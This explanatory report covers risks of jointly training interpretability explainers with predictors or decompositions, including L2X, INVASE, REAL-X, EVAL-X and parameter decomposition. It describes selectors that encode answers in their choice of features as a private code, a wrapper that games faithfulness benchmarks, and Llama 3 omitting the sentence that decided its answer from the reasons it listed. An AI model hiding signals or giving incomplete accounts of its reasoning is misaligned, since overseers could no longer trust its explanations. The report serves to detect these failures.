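# Risks of jointly training an explainer and the explanation it scores

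## What is trained together, and why that can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. During training, an optimizer changes the constants in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, in small steps to lower a number called the loss. Inspecting the weights reveals little, so some interpretability methods train a second network to explain the first. For each input, the second network scores every part of that input, or every part of the first network, and a high score means that the part mattered.

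Several of these methods train the explainer together with either the parts that receive its scores or the network whose accuracy is used to judge those scores. The jointly trained parts can then adapt to each other. As a result, the explanation may pass its own test because the explainer supplies information or selects a convenient computation, even though the scores have little to do with what the original model does.

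Suppose a trained network rates loan applications from the applicant's income, debts and postcode. It subtracts debts from income and gives the postcode a weight of zero, so an applicant with income 5 and debts 3 gets a rating of 2. This network is the *target model*, the one someone wants to explain. A *mask* is a set of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that multiply the parts, here the three inputs. The mask (1, 1, 0) keeps income and debts and deletes the postcode, and the rating stays at 2. Removing or weakening a part to see whether the output changes is *ablation*. Ablating debts moves the rating to 5, and halving them moves it to 3.5. An *importance score* summarises such tests for one input, and would be 1 for income, 1 for debts and 0 for postcode. The *explainer* is the auxiliary network that outputs the scores or the mask.

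Multiplying an input by zero is only a conventional way to remove it, and zero can itself carry information. Debts of zero, for example, are favourable information about an applicant. For this reason, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, replace whatever they remove with a learned filler vector.

They also describe a limit of ablation that they call hindsight bias. Suppose the loan model outputs only a verdict, "approve" whenever the rating is above zero. For the applicant above, the debts can now also be removed without changing the verdict, because the rating only rises from 2 to 5. But the model still subtracted them. Even when the test is run honestly, being able to remove a part on some input does not show that the model ignored it.

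### Why train an explainer at all

Three parts have 2³ = 8 possible on-or-off masks, few enough to try them all. With *n* parts there are 2ⁿ masks, which is about a million for 20 parts and about 10³⁰ for 100. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model into 38,912 parts, so the number of on-or-off masks has more than 11,700 digits. If masks can also take fractional values, there are infinitely many.

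The same exponential growth affects Shapley values, a popular importance score from game theory. They credit each feature with its average contribution across all subsets of the other features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact values require all 2ⁿ subsets of n features and are NP-hard to compute in general, which means no fast method is known for every case. Sampling some of the subsets reduces the computation, but it has to be repeated for each new input.

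Researchers can train an explainer once and then score any input with a single pass through it. This is called amortization, because it spreads the computation used for training over many inputs. For example, *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to output Shapley values directly.

Ordinary supervised learning would need correct scores to train the explainer on, but *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) points out that these can be intractable to compute, which is why people wanted an explainer in the first place. Most of these methods therefore grade the explainer by applying its mask, running a network on what remains, and comparing the result with the right output. The grade depends heavily on which network is used and whether it is allowed to change while the explainer trains.

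### One objective, three arrangements

Most of the methods in this report minimise some version of one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,D\big(y(x),\,F_\theta(x,m_\phi(x))\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m_\phi(x)\rVert\,\Big]$$

Here $m_\phi(x)$ is the mask that the explainer, with parameters $\phi$, outputs for input $x$. $F_\theta$ is the network, with parameters $\theta$, run with the mask applied. The reference $y(x)$ is the output to reproduce, either a label from the data or the target model's own output. $D$ measures the reconstruction error; a common choice is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. $\lVert m\rVert$ is the size of the mask, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on how much the mask keeps, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over inputs.

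Both terms are necessary. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) observe in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that without the penalty, an explainer could achieve a perfect loss by scoring every part 1 on every input. If the error term were removed instead, it could minimize the penalty by scoring everything 0. In the loan example, with squared error and $\lambda = 0.1$, keeping all three inputs gives a loss of 0.3, keeping income and debts gives 0.2, and keeping income alone gives 9.1. The correct mask, which keeps income and debts, has the lowest loss of all the on-or-off masks.

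In the first arrangement, $F_\theta$ is the target model itself, with its weights frozen. De Cao and colleagues use this arrangement. Their explainer reads the target model's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes) and masks as many input words as it can while keeping the output within a set margin of the original. Training changes only the explainer and the filler vector. FastSHAP also keeps the function it explains fixed, but it uses a different loss, which trains the explainer to predict how the output changes on randomly drawn feature subsets. The explainer's scores therefore never determine which subsets are run through the function.

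**Selector and predictor.** Here the explainer is a selector that picks input features, and it is trained together with $F_\theta$, a new predictor that must guess the label from those features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call these joint amortized explanation methods. Training a new predictor is reasonable because a model trained only on complete inputs may give meaningless outputs when features are missing. The design is still in use. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, train both networks under a single loss of the form above, with changes meant to stop the two from exploiting each other.

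Parameter decomposition splits a target model's weight matrices into pieces called *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. Many subcomponents add up to a weight matrix, and an *importance network* predicts how far each must be kept on a given input. The right split isn't known beforehand. Which subcomponents an input needs depends on how the matrix was split, and a good split leaves most of them unneeded on any given input, so the method learns the subcomponents and the importance network together.

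| Arrangement | What runs under the mask | What training may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The target model | The explainer, sometimes a filler value | The target model's weights |
| Selector and predictor | A new predictor | The selector and the predictor | The data, or the outputs of a model under study |
| Decomposition | A copy of the target model assembled from subcomponents | The subcomponents and the importance network | The target model's weights, which supply the reference output |

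In a decomposition, shown in the last row, the network that has to match the target model's answer consists of trainable pieces. The target model is frozen, but its weights only supply the answer to match and a total that the pieces should add up to. Freezing it therefore doesn't provide the safety of the first arrangement, although the row is easy to misread that way.

### Reporting and routing

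An explainer *reports* if its scores describe which parts the target model uses, and *routes* if its choice of parts itself helps produce the right output. It can do some of each.

A mixture-of-experts model has a gating function that sends each input to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the gate's choices are part of how the model computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier work on parameter decomposition, contrasts its method with such gates because the method ran the target model first and then estimated from gradients which components had influenced the output. The later methods replaced those estimates with a trained importance network, which looks much more like a gate because it switches parts on and off.

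The loan example also shows how routing can arise in a selector. A selector and a predictor train together on the verdicts, with a blank marker in place of every removed input. A faithful selection keeps income and debts, for a penalty of 0.2, but the pair can do better. The selector reads all three inputs, so it can subtract debts from income itself, then keep the postcode when the answer is "approve" and keep nothing otherwise. The predictor learns that a visible postcode means approval. Every prediction is then right, and the penalty never exceeds 0.1. Anyone reading the scores would wrongly conclude that the bank lends by postcode.

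This can't happen with the frozen loan model. Its postcode weight is zero, so showing or hiding the postcode doesn't change its output, and the explainer can't use the postcode to send it a private signal.

The general reason is visible in the formula. The explainer and its partner enter the loss only through the output under the mask and the size of the mask. Two pairs that agree on those get the same loss, whichever of them reports. And joint training searches a larger space. For any fixed partner $\theta^*$, including one that uses the selected features exactly as it should,

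$$\min_{\phi,\,\theta}\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta^*).$$

At its optimum, joint training therefore does at least as well on this loss as the best faithful explanation, but doing better is not evidence of a better explanation. Ellinson and colleagues go further for selectors, proving that the usual loss can favour leaving out important features.

The explanatory post *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* (2025) gives an example for decompositions. In it, a layer copies a two-number vector unchanged, so its weights form the identity matrix. A faithful decomposition has two subcomponents, one per axis, and a typical input needs both. An alternative has eight subcomponents with evenly spaced directions, each copying only the part of the vector that lies along its own direction. The importance network finds the direction nearest to the input and keeps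 only that subcomponent. Each input then needs one subcomponent instead of two, and the output is off by at most a fifth of the vector's length. Adding more directions shrinks the error further. The eight subcomponents sum to four times the identity matrix, but adding a couple of subcomponents that no input ever activates can correct the sum.

Here the importance network computes which way the input points, while the target layer only copies its input. This is possible because the mask changes with the input, so a layer that applies one fixed matrix in the target model becomes a set of matrices that the mask selects from. In the 2026 method, the mask can select separately at every position in a text. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes a more general form of the problem, in which a set of expert networks unrelated to the target model's mechanisms, plus one remainder, can add up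 to the true weights and reproduce the outputs without explaining anything about the model.

Both recent decomposition methods are designed to avoid this danger. They train with "unimportant" pieces restored at strengths that are either random or chosen to cause damage, rather than training on the plain mask. Bushnaq and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that training for near-perfect reconstruction under the plain mask would easily achieve it, but would not mean that the decomposition had captured more of the model.

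Freezing the target model does not entirely rule out routing. If masks can be fractional, an explainer for the loan model can set the mask on income to 0.4 and delete the other inputs. The rating is then exactly right with only one input kept, since 0.4 × 5 = 2, but the explainer has done the subtraction. Freezing guarantees only that a low loss reflects the target model's response to that mask.

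### Too weak or too capable

An explainer can fail in two ways that have opposite effects on the loss. A weak explainer misjudges which parts matter. If it scores a needed part too low, the error rises, and if it scores an unneeded part too high, the penalty rises, so monitoring the loss will often reveal the problem. A capable explainer can instead help to produce the answer, which lowers the loss, so training reinforces this fault.

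The obvious fix for a weak explainer is a bigger one, but each increase in capacity also makes the explainer more able to compute the answer itself. The developers of parameter decomposition want more capacity. In the 2025 method, a tiny network computed each subcomponent's importance from a single number, and Bushnaq and colleagues expected that arbitrary models would need something more expressive. The 2026 version uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to read activations from across the whole target model. Its developers still call it relatively simple for the task.

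De Cao and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately use a weak explainer. It is a set of shallow classifiers, each given only the hidden states up to a certain layer. If such a classifier can identify a word as dispensable, that is some evidence that those hidden states already contained the information. A powerful explainer would provide weaker evidence, because it might have computed the answer itself.

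In a reply under *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the post that announced the earlier method, its developers make a serious argument that the function choosing the masks can be almost arbitrarily expressive, provided that the output stays the same when the supposedly inactive components are partly restored in any combination. The masked network then cannot rely on the mask to do useful computation. The eight-direction trick fails this test because restoring the idle directions would spoil the copy. But the argument depends on how well the condition is checked, and training can try only a few of the infinitely many combinations at each step.

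## How a choice of features can carry the answer

L2X and INVASE popularized training a selector together with its own predictor. For each input, both look for a small set of features from which the predictor can still get the answer. They differ in how they sample that set and in how the training signal reaches the selector. But in both, the predictor can detect which features the selector kept, and that is enough for a private code in which the choice of features conveys the answer.

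### L2X keeps a fixed number of features

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X as a way to explain an existing classifier. L2X picks *k* features for each input, where *k* is a number set by the user. Its selector takes the whole input and outputs a probability $p_i$ for every feature.

To draw one feature with these probabilities, a program can add random noise $G_i$ (from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution) to each $\log p_i$ and take the feature with the largest sum. But a tiny change in $p_i$ almost never changes the winner, so the optimizer gets no hint about which way to adjust the selector. L2X therefore uses a soft version of the draw:

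$$C_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The entries of *C* are positive and add up to 1. When the temperature $\tau$ is small (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), nearly all the weight usually falls on one feature. L2X draws *k* of these vectors, each with fresh noise, and takes the largest entry for each feature across them. The result, $V$, is close to an on-or-off mask that keeps at most *k* features, since two draws can land on the same one.

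The predictor receives $V\odot x$, the input multiplied by the mask feature by feature, so a deleted feature arrives as roughly zero. The two networks then share one objective:

$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log g_\theta\big(Y\mid V_\phi(x)\odot x\big)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is a label drawn from the target model's output on the full input, and $g_\theta$ is the probability the predictor gives to that label. This is the error term of the general loss. It needs no penalty because the limit *k* already keeps the mask small. The noise comes from outside both networks, so the gradient can pass back through the predictor and the mask to the selector's probabilities. After training, L2X ranks the features by the selector's scores and reports the top *k*, without using the predictor.

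Chen and colleagues derive the objective from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Up to a constant, the information that the selected features $X_S$ carry about $Y$ is the average of $\log p(Y\mid X_S)$. The true distribution $p(Y\mid X_S)$ is usually unknown, so the objective uses the predictor's estimate of it, which on average scores no higher than the true distribution. Raising the objective should therefore increase the information in the selected features.

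*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many explanation methods based on removing features into one framework, states the condition for this argument. The predictor's output must equal $p(Y\mid X_S=x_S)$, the distribution of the label given the values of the selected features. Joint training can favor a different output because the predictor is trained on a feature set *S* only with inputs for which the selector chose *S*. Its best prediction therefore depends on the selector's choice of *S* as well as the feature values.

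### INVASE lets the number vary

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) dropped the fixed *k*, so one patient's explanation can have two features and another's seven. Its selector also reads the whole input but outputs a separate probability of keeping each feature. Independent coin flips with those probabilities then produce the mask *s*.

The predictor gets the input with a special marker in place of each deleted feature. It also gets the mask itself as a second input, as the equations in the literature survey *INVASE* (2021) show. That way it cannot mistake a deleted debt for a debt of zero. A third network, the baseline, predicts the label from all the features. The selector minimizes

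$$\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{\log b(y\mid x)-\log f(y\mid x^{(s)},s)+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0}_{\ell(s)}\big]$$

where *b* is the baseline, *f* is the predictor, $x^{(s)}$ is the masked input and $\lVert s\rVert_0$ counts the kept features.

INVASE does not soften its coin flips. It borrows a method from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats what worked. The selector tries a mask, the other two networks supply the loss $\ell(s)$, and the gradient is

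$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(s)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(s\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi(s\mid x)$ is the probability of drawing that mask. A step against this gradient makes masks with a low loss more likely. The baseline's term is the same for every mask, so it changes nothing on average and only makes the estimates less noisy. Meanwhile the predictor trains on the masks that the selector draws.

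The two gradients work differently, but each of them rewards any mask that makes the predictor right, whatever the reason.

Showing the mask to a predictor is harmless if the mask is unrelated to the answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) also gives its network both the masked input and the mask, but draws the training masks at random for each example, so the network can't learn to infer the label from the mask. In L2X and INVASE, a network that receives the entire input produces the mask, so the mask can carry information about the label.

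### Counting the messages

If a selector keeps exactly *k* of *n* features, it has $\binom{n}{k}$ masks to choose from. A *bit* is the information in one answer to an even yes-or-no question, and picking out one of *M* possibilities takes $\log_2 M$ bits. The choice of features can therefore carry up to

$$\log_2\binom{n}{k}\ \text{bits}$$

before anyone looks at the values of those features.

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If the selector may keep only one of the 784 pixels, its choice can carry $\log_2 784\approx 9.6$ bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. Joint training could produce a code that uses ten pixels in a blank corner of the image, one for each digit. The selector would recognise a 7 and keep the pixel assigned to 7. The predictor would only have to look up that pixel's position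 in a ten-entry table.

For this to work, the predictor must be able to tell a kept pixel from a deleted one. INVASE guarantees this by passing the mask to the predictor. L2X multiplies the image by the mask, so a black pixel, whose value is zero, looks the same whether the selector keeps it or not. The selector then has to signal with nonzero pixels, unless the images have a nonzero background.

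Training can reach such a code gradually. Early on, the selector may by chance keep a certain pixel slightly more often for 3s than for other digits. The predictor learns this correlation and assigns a higher probability to 3 whenever its input includes that pixel. Keeping the pixel on a 3 now lowers the loss, so the selector does it more often, which makes the predictor's output more reliable.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the code can be optimal for the joint objective. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input, for any penalty that increases with the number of features kept. For uncertain labels, which are common in real data, they extend the counting by letting each mask stand for a list of class probabilities, such as "70% a 4, 30% a 9". Allowing at most *k* of *n* features gives $\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$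 masks. With at most two pixels out of 784, the masks can stand for 307,721 different lists.

The same arithmetic applies to the experiments in the L2X paper:

| Task | Choice of features | Possible masks | Bits available | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 1 of 784 pixels | 784 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 or 8 (Chen and colleagues) | 4 of 49 patches | 211,876 | 17.7 | 1 |
| Positive or negative film review (Chen and colleagues) | 10 of 400 word positions | about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 64.5 | 1 |

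These are upper limits, and the predictor may be unable to use all of this information. In the film review experiment, Chen and colleagues used a predictor that averages the vectors of the kept words. Averaging discards word order, so the explainer could not have encoded the answer in the positions of the words alone, but it could still have encoded it in the choice of words.

Explanations other than masks can also encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues warn about an explainer that outputs the coefficients of a small linear model for each input. It could compute the answer from the input and encode it in the coefficients.

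### What jointly trained selectors did in practice

Jethani and colleagues ran L2X, INVASE and a third joint method of their own, BASE-X, on MNIST, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For each method they tried several settings and kept the one that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a network that saw the whole image. That network classified 97.8% of the digits correctly.

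For L2X, the rule resulted in a single selected pixel per image. L2X's own predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from that pixel, even though the brightness of one pixel is not enough to tell ten digits apart. A predictor that Jethani and colleagues trained separately got only 11.4% right from the same selections, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. L2X's selector had therefore classified the digits itself and encoded the result in its choice of pixel.

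The rule for choosing *k* favours shorter explanations because they are easier to read. With a joint method, it also favours settings where the explainer encodes the answer in its choice of features, since the predictor can then stay accurate with very few features.

The other two methods also scored well with their own predictors, 93.1% for INVASE and 92.8% for BASE-X, but their masks looked different. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping few or no pixels. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization with so many features. INVASE's explanations are therefore unhelpful too, but they are weaker evidence that masks encode the answer, because a mask that hardly changes between digits can carry little information about which digit it is.

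They repeated the comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays, labelled either normal or as showing an enlarged heart. Radiologists diagnose this condition from the heart's outline and its width relative to the chest, so a faithful selector should mark those edges. A network that saw the full image was 78.0% accurate. L2X reached 75.0% with *k* = 10 and BASE-X reached 74.3%, yet the selections of all three joint methods left out many of the pixels a radiologist would need. With only 300 test images, small differences between the methods mean little, but the mismatch between accuracy and selected regions is large.

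Chen and colleagues had reported much better results for L2X, and those results still have some value. They tested the selections by giving the masked input to the target model instead of the jointly trained predictor. The target model had never trained with the selector, so it could not have learned a private code. Its predictions from four patches of a digit matched its predictions from the full image in 95.8% of cases. For film reviews, its predictions from ten words matched those from the full text in 90.8% of cases. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, inferred the same sentiment as the model from the ten words in 84.4% of cases.

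So L2X does not always produce unreadable codes, but nothing in its objective prevents them. Whether they appear seems to depend on the task, the budget *k* and what the predictor can read. Jethani and colleagues also object to the test with the target model, because that model was trained only on complete inputs.

### Features that decide which other features matter

The one-pixel explanations are at least easy to distrust, because anyone can see that the pixel is irrelevant. Jethani and colleagues describe a second failure, in which every selected feature matters but an important one is missing.

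In one medical example, a patient has chest pain. Troponin is a protein that shows up in the blood after heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, an image of the heart helps predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. The prediction depends on troponin for every patient, but a joint selector can leave it out by using the troponin level to choose which image to show. The predictor can then infer from the kind of image whether troponin was abnormal, so it predicts just as well, and the selector is penalized for one fewer feature.

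Jethani and colleagues call these *control flow features*, after the branching instructions in a computer program. They prove that if the label comes from a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features, the best solution of the joint objective drops the features that only decide the branching.

One test of this used three artificial datasets with eleven random features each. In the first, the sign of feature 11 decides whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. The other two follow the same pattern with different groups of features. A correct explanation always includes feature 11. L2X included it in 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of its explanations on the three datasets, and INVASE in 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%.

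According to the theorem, these rates should be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute the gap to incomplete training in INVASE, and in L2X to a *k* large enough to include the extra feature. Better optimization would therefore have made the explanations worse. Accuracy did not reveal the problem. INVASE's predictor was right 71.3% of the time on the first dataset, slightly more than the 70.1% for a selector that was trained against a separate predictor and always kept feature 11.

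In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues extended the result to what they call *switch features*, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. Suppose a stand sells ice cream when the temperature is at least 25°C and otherwise sells none. Temperature is the only cause, so it should appear in every explanation. But the selector can delete it on all warm days and show it on cold ones. The predictor learns that a blank means warm, so it is right every day. If 70% of days are warm, the explanations leave out the only relevant feature 70% of the time.

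Here the selector can convey the answer through the deleted feature's absence, without using any other feature. The range can also matter indirectly. In another example from Ellinson and colleagues, temperature decides which drinks determine a café's profit, and the same trick works. They derive a lower bound on how often a joint method can misidentify features in this way, and report that the observed rates were often close to it.

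### A definition of encoding

These cases look quite different, and for several years researchers recognised encoding mostly by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) gave a general definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

Let $e(x)$ be the mask that an explainer outputs for input $x$, and let $v$ be one particular mask. Write $x_v$ for the values of the features that $v$ keeps, and let $E_v$ be 1 if $e(x)=v$ and 0 otherwise. Someone who reads an explanation learns two things: the values, $x_v=a$, and the fact that the explainer chose this mask, $E_v=1$. The explainer *encodes* if there is a set of explanations, with a probability above zero, in which every pair $(v,a)$ satisfies

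$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

This says that the label $y$ and the choice $E_v$ are still statistically dependent once the values are known. Puli and colleagues prove that it amounts to two conditions holding together:

$$P(E_v=1\mid x_v=a)\neq 1$$

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=0)$$

The first condition is that the visible values do not already determine which mask the explainer would choose. The second is that learning which mask it chose changes what one should believe about the label.

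A small example from their paper uses three fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. The third coin is a switch. If it shows 1, the label is the first coin's value, and if it shows 0, the label is the second coin's value. The table compares four explainers. The last one needs an extra coin that doesn't affect the label.

| What the explainer shows | What a reader might see | Chance that the label is 1, from the values alone | Chance once the choice is known | Encodes? |
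|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that the switch points to | First coin is 1 | 3/4 | 1 | Yes |
| That coin and the switch | First coin is 1, switch is 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Always the first coin | First coin is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| The first or second coin, depending on the irrelevant coin | First coin is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |

The first explainer meets both conditions. When the first coin is 1, the switch is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so from the coin's value alone, the label is 1 with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. But the explainer shows the first coin only when the switch is 1, so anyone who knows this rule and sees a 1 can be certain that the label is 1.

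The second explainer fails the first condition because the switch is now visible and determines the choice. It also predicts the label perfectly, and its mask still varies from input to input, which shows that a selector can adapt to each input without encoding. The fourth explainer fails the second condition because its choice, though impossible to predict from the visible values, is unrelated to the label.

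A limit on the number of features can make encoding unavoidable. In this example, no single coin determines the label, so any explainer that shows one coin and still allows perfect prediction must convey the missing information through which coin it shows. L2X with *k* = 1 would face this situation. Puli and colleagues note that people often impose such limits to keep explanations readable.

The definition covers the one-pixel digits, where the pixel's position encodes the answer, and the missing control flow features. It also covers subtler encodings, where the selected words look like real evidence. Suppose a review calls the day "terrible" and the film "not great". An explainer could read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, and then display "terrible" because that word is more strongly associated with bad reviews. The prediction is right, but the displayed word describes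 the day. The Mechanical Turk test would not catch this, since people would also read "terrible" as negative, and grading by the target model would not reliably catch it either. Both tests are good at ruling out codes that only the explainer and the model trained with it understand, but here the displayed word suggests a negative review to any reader.

The definition of encoding does not depend on a predictor or on how the explainer was built, so encoding can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They wrote reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words it had based its choice on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it picked the adjective that actually applied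 to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. Llama 3 had not been trained with a predictor that rewarded this omission, an incentive that joint training adds.

The definition also does not cover one kind of false explanation. It can apply to a target model, with the model's outputs as the labels, but it concerns what predicts those outputs, not how the model computes them. Suppose postcodes closely track income. An explainer that always shows the loan applicant's postcode cannot encode, because its choice never varies, and the postcode would predict the verdict fairly well even though the loan model gives it a weight of zero.

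## Training or testing with a separate predictor

A selector can pass the label through a private code only if the predictor learns to decode it. Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training the predictor on masks that keep or drop each feature by coin flip, so it never learns which features the selector keeps for which label. REAL-X trains a selector with such a predictor. EVAL-X is a predictor of the same kind that tests the selections of any finished explainer, and it produced the 11.4% score for L2X's one-pixel explanations.

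### How REAL-X trains a selector

Each training step of REAL-X uses a small batch of labelled inputs:

1. Flip a fair coin for every feature of every input, and mask the features that come up tails.
2. Update the predictor to predict the labels better from these randomly masked inputs.
3. Let the selector read each full input and draw its own mask.
4. Run the predictor on the inputs under the selector's masks. Update only the selector, to raise the probability of the correct label and to keep fewer features.

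Write $r$ for the coin-flip mask and $s$ for the selector's mask. The two networks then have separate objectives:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x^{(r)})\big]$$

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x^{(s)})-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big]$$

A joint method would have $s$ in both lines. The coin flips are independent of the input and the label, so a random mask carries no information about the label. The predictor's objective therefore splits into a separate prediction problem for each set of features $R$, and the best possible output for each is $p(y\mid x_R)$, the distribution of the label given only the values of those features. The mutual-information argument for L2X needed this distribution, which joint training did not supply.

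A selector could use a code that keeps a certain blank corner pixel whenever the digit is a 7. The random masks show the predictor that pixel on every kind of digit, and it is always black, so seeing it barely changes the predicted probabilities. Showing the pixel therefore gains the selector almost nothing and still incurs the penalty $\lambda$.

The predictor's training doesn't depend on the selector, so it can also finish before the selector's training begins. Jethani and colleagues tried this on their artificial datasets and got nearly the same results.

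### What EVAL-X does to the scores

To test an explainer, EVAL-X receives its selections and predicts the label. If the selector's own predictor was relying on a code, accuracy should fall. On MNIST it fell sharply for every joint method:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
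| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is the most informative comparison because it uses the same penalty and gradient method as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. On the chest X-rays, where guessing gets about half right, the accuracy of all three joint methods fell from at least 73% to between 51% and 54%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 (1 is best), compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

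REAL-X still lost seven points on MNIST, although its predictor and EVAL-X are trained the same way. The loss probably arose because the selector had adapted to the particular errors of its own predictor, which a freshly trained network does not share. A jointly learned code can't explain the loss.

On the artificial datasets, where one feature decides which others matter, REAL-X selected that feature every time. But on the first dataset, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. EVAL-X's accuracy on that dataset was only slightly higher with REAL-X's explanations (68.6%) than with L2X's (68.4%), even though L2X left the deciding feature out of three quarters of its explanations.

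### Where random masks fall short

If a fair coin decides whether to keep each of 784 pixels, about 392 are kept, with a standard deviation of 14. The chance of keeping at most one is around 10⁻²³³. Training for 500 passes over 60,000 images draws 30 million masks, so the predictor will almost certainly never see a one-pixel image, and its output for one is unreliable. This may explain L2X's score of 11.4%, since the digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the standard test set and a network that always answered "1" would score about the same. The verdict on L2X still holds, because no predictor could recover 96% accuracy from the brightness of one pixel, but the 11.4% is a poor estimate of what that pixel reveals.

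The optimality argument requires masks that are independent of the data and cover every set of features that matters, but the masks don't have to come from fair coin flips. FastSHAP, for example, trains a similar predictor on masks that keep $k$ of $n$ features with probability proportional to $1/(k(n-k))$. With 784 pixels, about 7% of those masks would keep exactly one pixel. In their own version of EVAL-X, Puli and colleagues collect the masks that the explainer actually produces and pair them with inputs at random. This covers the sets that matter and removes the dependence between mask and label.

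Even with good coverage, the predictor only approximates $p(y\mid x_R)$. Jethani and colleagues checked this approximation on data with eleven features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 feature subsets, which would be infeasible with 784 pixels. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. On the first dataset, REAL-X's selections had an AUROC of 0.774 with EVAL-X and 0.798 with the separate models. The other gaps were of similar size or smaller, and the ranking of methods hardly changed.

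Training the predictor separately stops it from learning a code, but a selector can still use the predictor's errors as one. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two coins shows 1, and two other features are pure noise. Suppose the predictor is badly wrong on small subsets of features, and outputs 1 when given only the first noise feature and 0 when given only the second. A selector can then compute the label from the coins and reveal whichever noise feature makes the predictor output that label. This earns the selector a perfect score, even though the predictor never adapted to it.

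Masked inputs may also look unlike anything in the real data. This matters most for tests that run the target model itself on masked text, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to distinguish whole film reviews from masked versions, which contained either only the highlighted words or everything else. A wrapper around the model then changed its confidence only on the masked versions. Predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews stayed the same, but the combined score on two standard faithfulness measures rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on average. Even randomly chosen highlights reached 0.77.

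Retraining a network on masked inputs adds such inputs to its training distribution, but Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained network is no longer the one people wanted to explain.

### Which scores can detect encoding

EVAL-X removes the reward for a private code, but it can still reward an explainer that uses hidden features to choose which evidence to show. Puli and colleagues say a score *weakly detects* encoding if the explanations with the best possible score never encode. It *strongly detects* encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every one that does.

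They test the scores on the three coins and their switch, but with a label that is wrong 10% of the time. EVAL-X's score here is the average log-probability that $p(y\mid x_v)$ gives to the true label, so values closer to zero are better. The table includes two of their results and extends the calculation to the other entries:

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X log score | STRIPE-X score |
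|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that the switch points to, and the switch | No | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that the switch points to | Yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the first coin | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the switch | No | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

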